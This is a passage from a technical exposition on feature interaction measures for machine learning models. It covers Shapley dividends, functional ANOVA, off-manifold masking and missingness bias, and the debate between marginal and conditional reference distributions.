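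The spread across rows also shows how precise the average is, and Merrick and Taly use it to compute confidence intervals for Shapley values. For interactions, the sampling error can be large. When Oh repeatedly resampled the background rows for a random forest, the scores of truly interacting pairs had a standard deviation of about 27% of their mean.

### Additive functions receive no interactions

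For an additive function $f(x) = c + \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, the marginal value function is

$$v(S) = c + \sum_{i \in S} g_i(x_i) + \sum_{i \notin S} \mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)].$$

Restoring feature $i$ changes this by $g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$, regardless of which other features are present. Every mixed difference and every dividend of two or more features is therefore zero. Correlations in the data do not affect this result, because each expectation involves only one feature.

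The same holds for a set of features that does not interact within a non-additive function. Every fixed baseline gives that set a dividend of zero, so an average over baselines does too. The main attraction of fixed and marginal references is that a nonzero interaction, if computed exactly, shows that the network itself combines the features. A zero is only weak evidence that it doesn't, since the zero may come from cancellation.

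The guarantee applies to the trained model, which may have interactions that the data-generating process lacks. Oh tested this with the additive function $x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 - x_4$. When the function itself was the model, every pair scored zero. Oh then fitted three kinds of model to noisy samples from the function. The largest pair score was about 7% of the output's standard deviation for a random forest, 5% for boosted trees, and 2% for a neural network. Oh's mixed difference is exactly zero on every background row for an additive model, so these scores reflect small interactions that the models had learned.

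Estimating each $v(S)$ from a fresh random sample can break the guarantee. Suppose $f = x_1 + x_2$, the features are independent with variance 1, and each estimate uses 100 new rows. The sampling errors in $v(\{1\})$, $v(\{2\})$ and $v(\emptyset)$ then don't cancel, and the estimated interaction has a standard deviation of 0.2 around its true value of zero. If every $v(S)$ uses the same 100 rows, the estimate is exactly zero.

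The measured interactions also depend on which output $v$ measures. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) points out that the interaction in $x_1x_2$ disappears after taking a logarithm, because $\log(x_1x_2) = \log x_1 + \log x_2$ for positive features. Similarly, a classifier that is additive in its log-odds usually has interactions in its probabilities.

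### Functional ANOVA for independent features

So far, each dividend has been a number for one input. If we let the input vary, the dividends become functions, and for independent features they form the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. With two features, its terms are

$$f_\emptyset = \mathbb{E}[f(X)], \qquad f_1(x_1) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_1,X_2)] - f_\emptyset, \qquad f_{12} = f - f_1 - f_2 - f_\emptyset,$$

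and $f_2$ has the same form as $f_1$.

Because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, averaging $f_{12}$ over either feature gives zero. Averaging over $X_1$, for example, turns $f$ into $f_2 + f_\emptyset$ and $f_1$ into zero, so the terms of $f_{12}$ cancel. The interaction is therefore uncorrelated with every function of a single feature. This makes $f_{12}$ the pure interaction, which is what remains of $f$ after subtracting its best additive approximation in average squared error.

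Since the terms are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the output:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathrm{Var}(f_1) + \mathrm{Var}(f_2) + \mathrm{Var}(f_{12}).$$

Dividing each term's variance by the total variance gives its share, between 0 and 100%, which measures the strength of an interaction over the whole distribution of inputs. Herren and colleagues stress that dividends always add up to the output, but that interpreting them as shares of variance requires an independent reference distribution, such as one that draws each feature separately. With dependent features, a term's contribution can be negative, so it can't be read as a variance. Fumagalli and colleagues found such a negative contribution for latitude and longitude together in a model of California house prices.

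Zhou, Xiong and Singh (2018), in *Building Bayesian Neural Networks with Blocks*, computed these terms for trained neural networks by averaging over each feature separately. With $n$ sample values for each of $p$ features, a full calculation covers $n^p$ combinations. They reduced the computation by building the network as a sum of smaller networks and penalising each one for using many inputs. If no small network depends on more than $c$ features, the factor $n^p$ falls to $n^c$.

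They tested the method on the function $10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3-0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5$ with independent, uniformly distributed inputs. It correctly identified $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the interacting pair. Although these two features appear only as a product, the typical size of their interaction over the data was about 1.5, compared with about 2.4 for each of their main effects.

### Two independent bits

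The simplest product shows how far the shares depend on the data. Let $f = x_1x_2$, where each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The output is 1 only if both are, so this is the logical AND. The terms are

$$f_\emptyset = p^2, \qquad f_1 = p(x_1-p), \qquad f_2 = p(x_2-p), \qquad f_{12} = (x_1-p)(x_2-p).$$

Each bit has variance $p(1-p)$. The two main effects therefore have a combined variance of $2p^3(1-p)$, and the interaction has a variance of $p^2(1-p)^2$. The total is $p^2(1-p)(1+p)$, which makes the interaction's share

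$$\frac{p^2(1-p)^2}{p^2(1-p)(1+p)} = \frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

| $p$ | Variance of main effects | Variance of interaction | Interaction's share | Interaction at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0081 | 82% | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 | 33% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1458 | 0.0081 | 5% | 0.01 |

The function is the same in every row. When ones are rare, knowing that $x_1 = 1$ barely changes the expected output, because $x_2$ is probably 0. When ones are common, $x_2$ is probably 1, so the output usually equals $x_1$. A network that computes AND perfectly could therefore look almost purely interactive on one dataset and almost additive on another.

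The interaction's variance is the same at $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$, and only the main effects differ. Reporting just the interaction's share of the total variance would hide this.

Herren and colleagues describe a related diagnostic, the ratio of the variance of a feature's main effect to the variance of all the terms that involve the feature. A ratio near 1 means the feature acts mostly alone. For AND, the two variances are $p/(1+p)$ and $1/(1+p)$ of the total variance, so the ratio is $p$.

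### AND, OR and constants that move between terms

OR equals $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, so its interaction is $-(x_1-p)(x_2-p)$, which is the interaction of AND with the sign reversed. Lengerich and colleagues make this point for bits that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The main effects are then identical, and the two functions differ only in the constant and in the sign of the interaction. For other values of $p$ the main effects differ too, with slopes of $p$ for AND and $1-p$ for OR. At $p = 0.1$, the interaction's share of the variance is 82% for AND but only 5% for OR.

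Lengerich and colleagues are concerned with models that people write as a sum of main effects and interactions and then interpret term by term. Such a sum is not unique. Exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, can take either of these forms:

$$x_1 + x_2 - 2(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \;=\; -x_1 - x_2 + 2(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2).$$

In the form on the left, each feature raises the output and the interaction lowers it. On the right, the signs are reversed, so a reader comparing the terms would draw contradictory conclusions about the same function. When each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the functional ANOVA gives a constant of 0.5, no main effects, and an interaction of $-2(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)$.

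The same problem affects the standard statistical model with a product term, $a + bx_1 + cx_2 + dx_1x_2$. As with a change of baseline, one can re-centre the product on any constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$dx_1x_2 = d(x_1-\alpha)(x_2-\beta) + d\beta x_1 + d\alpha x_2 - d\alpha\beta.$$

The last three terms then become part of the main effects and the constant, and every prediction stays the same. Lengerich and colleagues set $a = 0$ and $b = c = d = 1$, with independent features that follow a standard normal distribution. The re-centred product accounts for a third of the output's variance when $\alpha = \beta = 0$, and for all of it when $\alpha = \beta = -1$, because both main effects then vanish.

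They recommend the functional ANOVA, which chooses the terms to minimize the variance of the interaction. For independent features, this sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the means.

This leads Lengerich and colleagues to reinterpret a simulation study of genetic data in which Wright, Ziegler and König concluded that random forests are poor at learning interactions. Wright and colleagues simulated one outcome as $x_1x_2$, labelled "interaction only", and another as $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, labelled "synergistic". According to Lengerich and colleagues, the pure interaction is equally strong in both, but the main effects are three times as strong in the second. They conclude that random forests more readily find interactions between features with strong main effects, which is less pessimistic than the original conclusion.

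The decomposition is unique only for a fixed distribution. Lengerich and colleagues also decomposed models trained to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They used a uniform distribution, the observed distribution, and a mixture of the two, and the strength of the main effects varied considerably across the three. They prefer the true data distribution but acknowledge that it is seldom known.

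### Where the reference distribution is centred

Herren and colleagues compared several reference distributions on the same functions, each time explaining the input $(1,1,1)$. One function was

$$f = -2x_1 + 1.5x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 2x_2x_3.$$

They report Shapley values, which give half of a pair's dividend to each feature. The dividends behind them, for a zero baseline and two distributions with independent features, are as follows:

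| Reference | Constant | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone | Feature 3 alone | Interaction of 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0 | −2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Normal around 0, standard deviation 1 | 0 | −2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Normal around (1, 1, 1), standard deviation 0.25 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows agree because no feature in this function has a power above one. The same two references give different main effects for another test function, which is additive and contains the term $1.5|x_2|$. Neither reference produces an interaction there, but feature 2's main effect is 1.5 with the zero baseline and 0.31 with the standard normal distribution, because $|x_2|$ is 0 at the baseline and averages about 0.8 over the distribution.

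The last row of the table assigns the whole output to the constant because its reference distribution is centred on the explained input. The input is then compared with near neighbours that lie equally on both sides, so the differences cancel. Merrick and Taly recommend reading such results as contrasts between the input and the chosen references. For the same loan decision, averaging over all applicants therefore makes a different comparison from averaging over near-identical ones.

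The zero is partly due to cancellation and partly due to the small size of the individual interactions. For a single draw from the local distribution, the interaction of features 2 and 3 has an average absolute size of about 0.08, compared with 2 for the zero baseline. The interaction is a product of two distances, so halving the standard deviation divides its typical size by four, while the typical main effect shrinks only by about half. Smooth functions therefore look more additive under narrow reference distributions than under broad ones. In a ReLU network, if the input, the references and all their mixtures fall on the same linear piece, every measured interaction is exactly zero, however strongly the features interact elsewhere.

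## Masked inputs unlike the training data

Most values of $v(S)$ come from inputs that mix original and replacement values. Real data may almost never contain such a mixture, even when each value is common on its own. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of replacing pregnancy status without regard to sex, which evaluates the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Researchers call such inputs off-manifold because they picture realistic inputs as a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible inputs.

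A network returns a number for an input describing a pregnant man, as it does for any other input. But training only reduces the network's error on the training examples, and none of them determines the output for pregnant men, which depends on how the fitted function extends beyond the data. Sarpong and Commey call a model's behaviour on such inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation".

### Corners without data

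When features are correlated, the mixed difference relies heavily on inputs unlike the training data. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal throughout the data, and the baseline is a realistic pair, such as the two means. The unmasked input $(x_1,x_2)$ and the fully masked input $(b_1,b_2)$ then both lie near the diagonal, where the data fall. The partly masked inputs $(x_1,b_2)$ and $(b_1,x_2)$ lie away from it unless $(x_1,x_2)$ is close to the baseline. The model is therefore extrapolating in two of the four evaluations, and these have as much weight in the mixed difference as the other two.

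Hooker and Mentch examined model outputs in those corners. In their simulation, the target is $x_1$ plus a little noise, while $x_2$ is irrelevant but has a correlation of about 0.9 with $x_1$. They trained 100 networks with 20 hidden units each on such data. The outputs varied between networks much more away from the diagonal than along it. If retraining shifts the output at each empty corner independently, with standard deviation $s$, then the mixed difference varies with a standard deviation of about $1.4s$, even though the target contains no interaction.

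Random forests, which average many decision trees, made more consistent errors. In a corner with no training data, each tree predicts from training examples at one end of the diagonal or the other, so the forest's output there depends on $x_2$ as well as $x_1$. Comparing retrained models would reveal the networks' disagreement but not the error that the forests share.

The size of the problem varies between models. In a larger simulation, Hooker and Mentch used an additive target with ten features, two of them correlated at 0.9. They scored each feature by shuffling its column and measuring how much the error grew. Networks and forests both ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same true coefficient, while linear models did not. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the simulation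 with networks that explained about 99% of the variance in new data. Their networks' scores stayed close to the values for independent features, and only the forests' scores rose.

A model with explicit product terms can make much larger errors. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with a product term for every pair of features to the Boston housing data, which has 506 rows and 13 features. The regression predicted unseen rows better than their neural network and random forest did. Yet on the mixed inputs used to compute one home's Shapley values, its predictions fell as low as −1000, when the average home value was 22.5 (in thousands of dollars). This home's actual value was 8.8, but its property-tax feature received a Shapley value of 448.

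For the neural network on the same data, Borgonovo and colleagues judge that extrapolation has a small overall effect. They also report that one feature's importance was about 300% higher with unrestricted shuffling than with replacements restricted to be consistent with the other features. That gap overstates the extrapolation error, because restricting the replacements lowers a correlated feature's score even when the model is the true function. In the ten-feature simulation, the restriction lowers the true score of each correlated feature from 0.167 to 0.033.

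### A product or two squares

Extrapolation errors might seem to be a defect of poorly fitted models. But two models can both fit the data almost perfectly and still have entirely different interactions. Compare the product $x_1x_2$ with the average of two squares:

$$\frac{x_1^2+x_2^2}{2} - x_1x_2 = \frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{2}.$$

When $x_2$ is close to $x_1$, the product $x_1x_2$ is close to the average of squares, $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$. At $(2, 1.95)$, the product is 3.9 and the average is 3.90125. At $(2,-1)$, which a masked evaluation could easily use, they are −2 and 2.5.

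Unlike the product, the average of squares is additive. Adding multiples of $(x_1-x_2)^2$ to either gives more functions that agree with both whenever $x_1 = x_2$. The table gives the dividends of three such functions at the input $(2,2)$, where each outputs 4. The replacements for the two features come from independent standard normal distributions.

| Function | Constant | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone | Interaction |
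|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| $(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2$ | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| $x_1^2+x_2^2-x_1x_2$ | 2 | 3 | 3 | −4 |

So data in which the two features nearly coincide barely constrain even the sign of the interaction.

If the features of real inputs are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, the root-mean-square gap between the product and the average of squares is $\sqrt{3}(1-\rho)$. At a correlation of 0.99, this gap is 0.017, while the output has a standard deviation of 1.4. Replacing the features independently sets the correlation to zero and increases the gap a hundredfold, to 1.7.

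More data would eventually separate the two functions, unless the features are identical. If the target has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, separating them by two standard errors takes about 33 observations at a correlation of 0.9 and about 3,300 at 0.99. Those figures apply when there are only two candidate functions. A network can represent far more, and its architecture, starting weights and training procedure determine which well-fitting function it learns.

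Statisticians met this problem in regression long before anyone measured interactions in neural networks. A common way to look for an interaction is to fit a model with linear terms and a product term but no squares. Suppose that the true function is the average of squares and the features are again standard normal. Least squares then gives the product term a coefficient of

$$\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho^2},$$

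which is 0 for independent features, 0.8 at a correlation of 0.5, and 0.99 at 0.9. The product term is standing in for the missing curvature. The usual remedy is to add the squares to the regression and check whether the product still helps. But the same expression is also the correlation between the product and the average of squares, so when the features are strongly correlated the regression has very little left with which to tell them apart. A neural network has no separate product coefficient to test in this way.

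### Spurious interactions in fitted models

In *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021) deliberately produced a spurious interaction. They used the test function that Zhou and colleagues had decomposed in their networks, in which features 4 and 5 appear only as $10x_4 + 5x_5$, and added noise and five irrelevant features. They drew 1,000 observations, fitted a random forest, and scored each pair of features with the H-statistic, Friedman and Popescu's measure based on marginal replacement. They then replaced $x_5$ with $0.3x_5 + 0.7x_4$, which gave it a correlation of about 0.92 with $x_4$. The refitted forest showed a moderate interaction between features 4 and 5, although the target only adds their effects.

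The interaction was real in the forest but absent from the process that generated the data, as with the models that Oh fitted to additive data. Correlation was one cause, and another was that forests pull their predictions towards the average. Inglis and colleagues found that this pull produced fainter spurious interactions even when the features were independent.

Their second example uses real data. A forest that predicted enrolment at 777 American colleges explained 96% of the variance in test data. The strongest interactions were among the numbers of applications, acceptances and full-time undergraduates, which are highly correlated. Inglis and colleagues plotted the forest's average prediction for each pair of these features, only within the region the data span. The surfaces looked linear in that region, so Inglis and colleagues concluded that the interactions were probably spurious.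 This check is easy for a pair of features, but such a plot can't show the thousands of pixels in an image.

In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) include neural networks in a simulation where the slope of $x_1$ is 3 when $x_3$ is positive and −3 otherwise. A method for finding the source of the interaction should therefore pick $x_3$. Their method divides the data into regions within which feature effects vary as little as possible. It can measure those effects by marginal replacement or by accumulated local effects, which move a feature only a short distance from values that occur in the data. They ran each setting 30 times with 1,000 observations.

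Up to a correlation of 0.7 between $x_1$ and $x_3$, both measures picked $x_3$ in every run. At 0.9, marginal replacement picked it in only 70% of the runs with neural networks, while accumulated local effects still picked it in all of them. Marginal replacement succeeded in 97% of runs with a statistical model that included the correct terms, so most of the failures came from how the networks extrapolated. These failures could not be detected from the networks' predictive accuracy, because their average squared test error was lower at a correlation of 0.9 (0.104) than for independent features (0.152).

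### Interactions that move to a proxy

Correlation can also change which features take part in a real interaction without removing it. If feature 3 is a noisy copy of feature 2, a model can fit an interaction between features 1 and 2 partly through feature 3.

Herbinger and colleagues simulated this with the target

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2x_1x_2,$$

where $x_3$ is $x_2$ plus noise with a variance of 0.09. The correlation between the two is about 0.89. A fourth feature has no effect on the target. They fitted a support vector machine, a flexible model that is not a neural network, to 300 or 500 observations and repeated this 30 times.

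Feature 3 had a high enough H-statistic that an analyst could take it for an interacting feature, depending on the threshold. When the region-finding method could split on any of the four features, it split on feature 3 in every setting.

A model could move part of the interaction from $x_2$ to its proxy $x_3$ by replacing $x_2$ in the product with a blend, so that the interaction becomes $-2x_1[(1-q)x_2 + qx_3]$. Here $q$ is the share that moves to the proxy, and the substitution adds $0.12q^2$ to the mean squared error. The fitted models had a test error of about 0.028, and the target had no noise of its own, so at most about half of the interaction could have moved. A closer copy would remove this limit. If the variance of the copying noise were 0.0009, moving the whole interaction to feature 3 would add only 0.0012 to the error.

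If a model uses a blend of feature 2 and its proxy, feature 3, masking feature 2 alone leaves feature 3's share of the interaction in place. The masked input also pairs the original $x_3$ with an unrelated $x_2$, which is rare in the data. Someone who concludes that the interaction with feature 2 is weak would be right about the model but would miss that the model depends on what both features measure.

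Herbinger and colleagues screen for spurious interactions by shuffling the target, refitting the model 100 times, and recording how much each feature's effect varies when there is nothing to learn. A feature passes only if its effect varies more in the original model than in 95% of the refitted ones. Feature 3 always failed, while features 1 and 2 almost always passed. The screen is useful, but it can let false interactions through when features depend strongly on one another and the spurious effect is easier to learn than the true one.

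### Black patches in images

Masked images are also unlike training images, and the masking itself can leave a visible pattern. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the resulting distortion missingness bias. They compared two models that are now old, a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of square patches. They painted patches black for the ResNet and left them out of the set for the transformer.

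When half of each photograph was blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was missing, they were mostly unrelated to its content. The transformer kept predicting a broad mix of classes, and when its prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

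This bias can create interactions that have nothing to do with what the patches show. Suppose that a class score is a sum of separate contributions from the visible patches, plus a penalty $h(k)$ that depends only on the number $k$ of black squares. With every other patch visible, the mixed difference of any two patches is

$$h(0) - 2h(1) + h(2).$$

If masking any one patch with a black square lowers the score by 0.1 and masking any two lowers it by 0.5, every pair of patches in the image has an interaction of −0.3, including two patches of empty sky. These interactions would be zero only if the drop in score were proportional to the number of squares, which is not the case for a network that suddenly switches its prediction to "crossword puzzle".

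Jain and colleagues showed how much the replacement colour can affect single-feature scores, though they did not measure interactions. Their scores came from LIME, which switches image regions on and off and fits a simple model to the results. The top-ranked regions for the ResNet agreed across eight replacement colours only slightly more than randomly chosen regions did. Removing the top-ranked regions also changed the ResNet's predictions about as fast as removing random ones. There is no obvious reason why a pairwise score computed from the same masked images would avoid either problem.

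*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) reports a remote sensing example in which covering part of the farmland in an image raised the model's score for "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. The paper attributes the increase to the covered image falling outside the training distribution. That is plausible, but we can't rule out from one image that the covered area contained something that had been lowering the score.

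In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found the same bias in medical models. In one example, a vision transformer correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but its answer changed to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. They also found the bias in a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and in boosted decision trees. On two of their three tabular datasets, using the trees' built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse.

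### Mask tokens in text

For text, researchers disagree about whether a mask token avoids the problem. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) both hold that a mask token removes a word's meaning without introducing out-of-distribution artefacts, and that zero and mean replacement do introduce them.

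*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) made an earlier argument that supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose someone trains BERT, an early language model, to classify the sentiment of single words, then explains its outputs by replacing each word with a mask token. The classifier never saw a lone mask token during this training, so its output for one depends largely on its pretrained weights, the random seed and the training settings. Yet every explanation compares the output for a word with the output for the mask token.

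The output on a fully masked text, $v(\emptyset)$, is added to the dividend of every set with an even number of words and subtracted from the dividend of every set with an odd number. If a different random seed raised this arbitrary value by 0.2 and changed nothing else, the dividends of all 45 pairs in a ten-word sentence would rise by 0.2, and every single-word and three-word dividend would fall by 0.2.

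Whether mask tokens are harmless depends on how the model was trained. Most large language models learn to predict the next token, so their training text need not contain a mask token. Even a model trained to fill in a few hidden words per passage will rarely have been trained on sentences with all but two words hidden, and a pair's dividend is calculated from the model's outputs on such sentences. The mask token may be a better choice than a zero embedding, but it can still introduce artefacts.

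Hase and colleagues propose also training the model on masked inputs, by adding a masked copy of every example to each training batch and keeping between 5% and 50% of its tokens. Their models became much more robust to masking but lost an average of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy across six datasets. Jain and colleagues reduced missingness bias in the ResNet by blacking out half of the patches during training. However, both methods produce a different network, whose interactions may not match those of the original.

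### Correcting the outputs instead

Another approach corrects the network's outputs on masked inputs without changing the network itself. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, start from calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence. They measured the calibration error of four image classifiers at different levels of masking. The table gives the largest error for each classifier, where zero means perfect calibration.

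| Model | Zero replacement | Blurring | Zero replacement, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.416 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.071 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.055 | 0.030 |

Blurring caused far smaller errors than zero replacement in three of the four models, but not in ResNet50. Ordinary calibration, fitted only to unmasked images, increased the largest error of the vision transformer (ViT) from 0.262 to 0.306. The correction in the last column divides the class scores by a different constant, called a temperature, for each level of masking.

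Sridhar and colleagues correct the class scores with a linear transformation, and get better results when they fit a separate one for each masking level. They found that the correction reduced missingness bias in all three kinds of model, often by more than retraining did. They describe the bias as a superficial property of the outputs, which suggests that people who can't retrain a model may still be able to reduce it.

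There is some evidence that such corrections improve single-feature scores. Decker and colleagues ranked the features of an electricity dataset, removed the top three, and retrained the model. The loss rose by 33% with the corrected ranking and by 24% with the original one, so the top three features in the corrected ranking mattered more.

Measuring interactions requires more caution because it compares outputs across masking levels, each of which now has its own correction. Suppose a class score is 2 with both features present, 1 with either alone, and 0 with neither, so the mixed difference is zero. If the temperature is 1 for the unmasked input and 1.25 when one feature is missing, the corrected scores are 2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The mixed difference is now 0.4, entirely because of the correction. In this example, the corrected scores no longer describe how the network combines its inputs,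 although they may still be better estimates of what the visible features imply about the class.

### Facts about the network off the data

One could object that the network is a fixed function, so an interaction measured on inputs unlike the training data is still a fact about that function. Hase and colleagues partly agree. They say that when replacing a feature lowers a trained model's confidence, the cause is unambiguous: the model is responding to the changed input. A model trained on such masked inputs would be a different model.

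Such facts matter whenever the unusual inputs can occur. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are readings from two sensors that normally agree, and that one network has learned $x_1x_2$ and another $(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2$. The two networks give nearly the same output on ordinary readings; at $(2,2)$, for example, both output 4. If the second sensor then fails and reports zero, the first network's output drops to 0 and the second's to 2. This difference can be detected before any failure by measuring the interaction with a zero baseline, which gives 4 for the first network and 0 for the second. Such facts also matter for a form whose blank fields default to zero, or for a new population in which two features no longer rise together.

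Hase and colleagues object that people expect an explanation to describe what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the explanation may depend on the random seed instead. In the sensor example, both functions fit the training data almost equally well. An interaction of 4 is therefore a sound warning about a sensor failure, but poor evidence that the readings interact in the process the network was trained to predict.

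A model's behaviour on masked inputs can also be a poor guide to its behaviour on real data. Sridhar and colleagues note that a dishonest developer can exploit masked inputs to hide a model's use of race or gender. The model can detect the artificial inputs that an explanation method generates and produce outputs for them that don't depend on race or gender, while still discriminating against real applicants. An auditor who accurately measured the model's responses to every masked input would still miss the interactions that affect people.

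## Conditional reference distributions and apparent interactions in additive models

Conditional replacement keeps masked inputs realistic by choosing replacement values based on the features that are kept. If a kept feature shows that a person is male, the replacement values for pregnancy status come only from men, so the network never receives an input describing a pregnant man. But this dependence can make features appear to interact even in a network that only adds up their separate effects.

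The conditional value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S],$$

the network's average output over examples that share the kept values. Researchers also call it observational or on-manifold, and they call the marginal value function interventional or off-manifold. When all features are independent, the two are the same.

Two networks that agree on all realistic inputs get the same conditional interactions, because the calculation uses no other inputs. For example, the product $x_1x_2$ and the average of squares $(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2$ nearly coincide when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with correlation 0.99. With independent replacements, their interactions at $(2,2)$ are 4 and 0. With conditional replacements, they are −2.93 and −2.94, so the average of squares has a large interaction even though it is additive.

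### Interactions in a sum

An additive function $f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$ has no interactions under marginal replacement, because each removed feature contributes a constant. Under conditional replacement, a removed feature $i$ instead contributes $\mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i) \mid X_S = x_S]$, where $S$ is the set of features kept. This contribution can change when another feature is added to $S$, so the contributions may not cancel in the mixed difference.

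Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. Given $X_1 = x_1$, the mean of $X_2$ is $\rho x_1$, and the same holds with the features swapped. For $f = x_1 + x_2$, the four values are

$$v(\emptyset) = 0, \quad v(\{1\}) = (1+\rho)x_1, \quad v(\{2\}) = (1+\rho)x_2, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = x_1+x_2.$$

The dividend of the pair is therefore

$$x_1 + x_2 - (1+\rho)x_1 - (1+\rho)x_2 = -\rho(x_1+x_2).$$

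At $\rho = 0.8$ and the input $(1,1)$, each main effect is 1.8 and the interaction is −1.6. Marginal replacement gives main effects of 1 and no interaction.

The interaction is negative because the features share information. Restoring feature 1 alone raises the expected output by 1 directly, and by another 0.8 because feature 2 is then probably high as well. Restoring feature 2 alone also raises it by 1.8. The two main effects add up to 3.6, although the output is only 2, because they include each feature once at its full value and again as a prediction from the other feature. The interaction of −1.6 corrects for this double counting.

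A feature that the function ignores can take part too. For $f = x_1$, keeping only feature 2 gives $v(\{2\}) = \rho x_2$, because $x_2$ helps to predict $x_1$. Feature 2 receives a main effect of $\rho x_2$, and the pair receives an interaction of $-\rho x_2$. At the same input and correlation as before, the dividends are:

| Function | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
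| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1.8 | 1.8 | −1.6 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The conditional interaction for any linear function $ax_1 + bx_2$ is $-\rho(bx_1 + ax_2)$, which is zero at every input only if the features are uncorrelated or the function is constant. When two features are normal and correlated, every nonconstant function, linear or not, has a conditional interaction. For such features, a nonzero score is therefore not evidence that a network combines them.

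A negative correlation causes undercounting instead of double counting. At $\rho = -0.8$ and $(1,1)$, each main effect is only 0.2, because a high value of one feature tends to occur with a low value of the other. The interaction is +1.6, which looks like the two features reinforcing each other.

Single-feature scores can hide these apparent interactions. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) examine $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ and find that correlated features split the credit between them. If the only correlation is 0.8 between features 2 and 3, their Shapley values move from 2 and 3 to 2.4 and 2.6. The corresponding dividends are main effects of 4.4 and 4.6 and an interaction of −4.

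### Intervention or missing knowledge

The dispute over conditional replacement began with single-feature scores, and it turns on what it means to remove a feature.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that removing a feature means intervening on the model's inputs. How far an input is responsible for an output depends on what would happen if someone set that input to another value. The paper distinguishes a real-world feature, such as a person's income, from the number someone enters into the program. Typing in a different income does not change the age in the next field, even if income and age are correlated in the population. The other inputs should therefore keep their usual joint distribution, which leads to the marginal value function. In the notation of causal inference, this is $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, where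 $do$ means setting a value rather than observing it. The argument assumes only that a program's inputs determine its output, so it needs no causal theory of income and age.

Janzing and colleagues' main counterexample to conditioning is $f = x_1$ with two binary features that are always equal and equally likely to be 0 or 1. At $(1,1)$, the conditional value is 0.5 when both features are removed and 1 when at least one is kept. Each feature therefore has a main effect of 0.5 and the pair has an interaction of −0.5, which gives the unused second feature a Shapley value of 0.25. They argue that this disqualifies the conditional version, since $f$ does not depend on the second feature.

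Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead treat a removed feature as one whose value we don't know. $v(S)$ should then be the best guess of $f(x)$ given only the features in $S$, and the conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. Giving credit to a feature that $f$ doesn't use then makes sense, because the feature helps predict the output when the other inputs are unknown.

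*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) adds the premise that models with the same behaviour on the data should get the same explanation. Frye et al. trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on sex. The two networks made identical predictions on 98.5% of the data. The marginal Shapley value for sex was zero in the fine-tuned network, while the conditional values were similar for both. Someone checking for discrimination would want to know that the predictions still track sex. But a conditional interaction between sex and occupation would not show that the network combines them, because the network may ignore the sex column and infer sex from other columns.

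Frye and colleagues also work out what happens when a classifier's outputs match the true probabilities. The value function becomes

$$v(S) = p(y \mid x_S),$$

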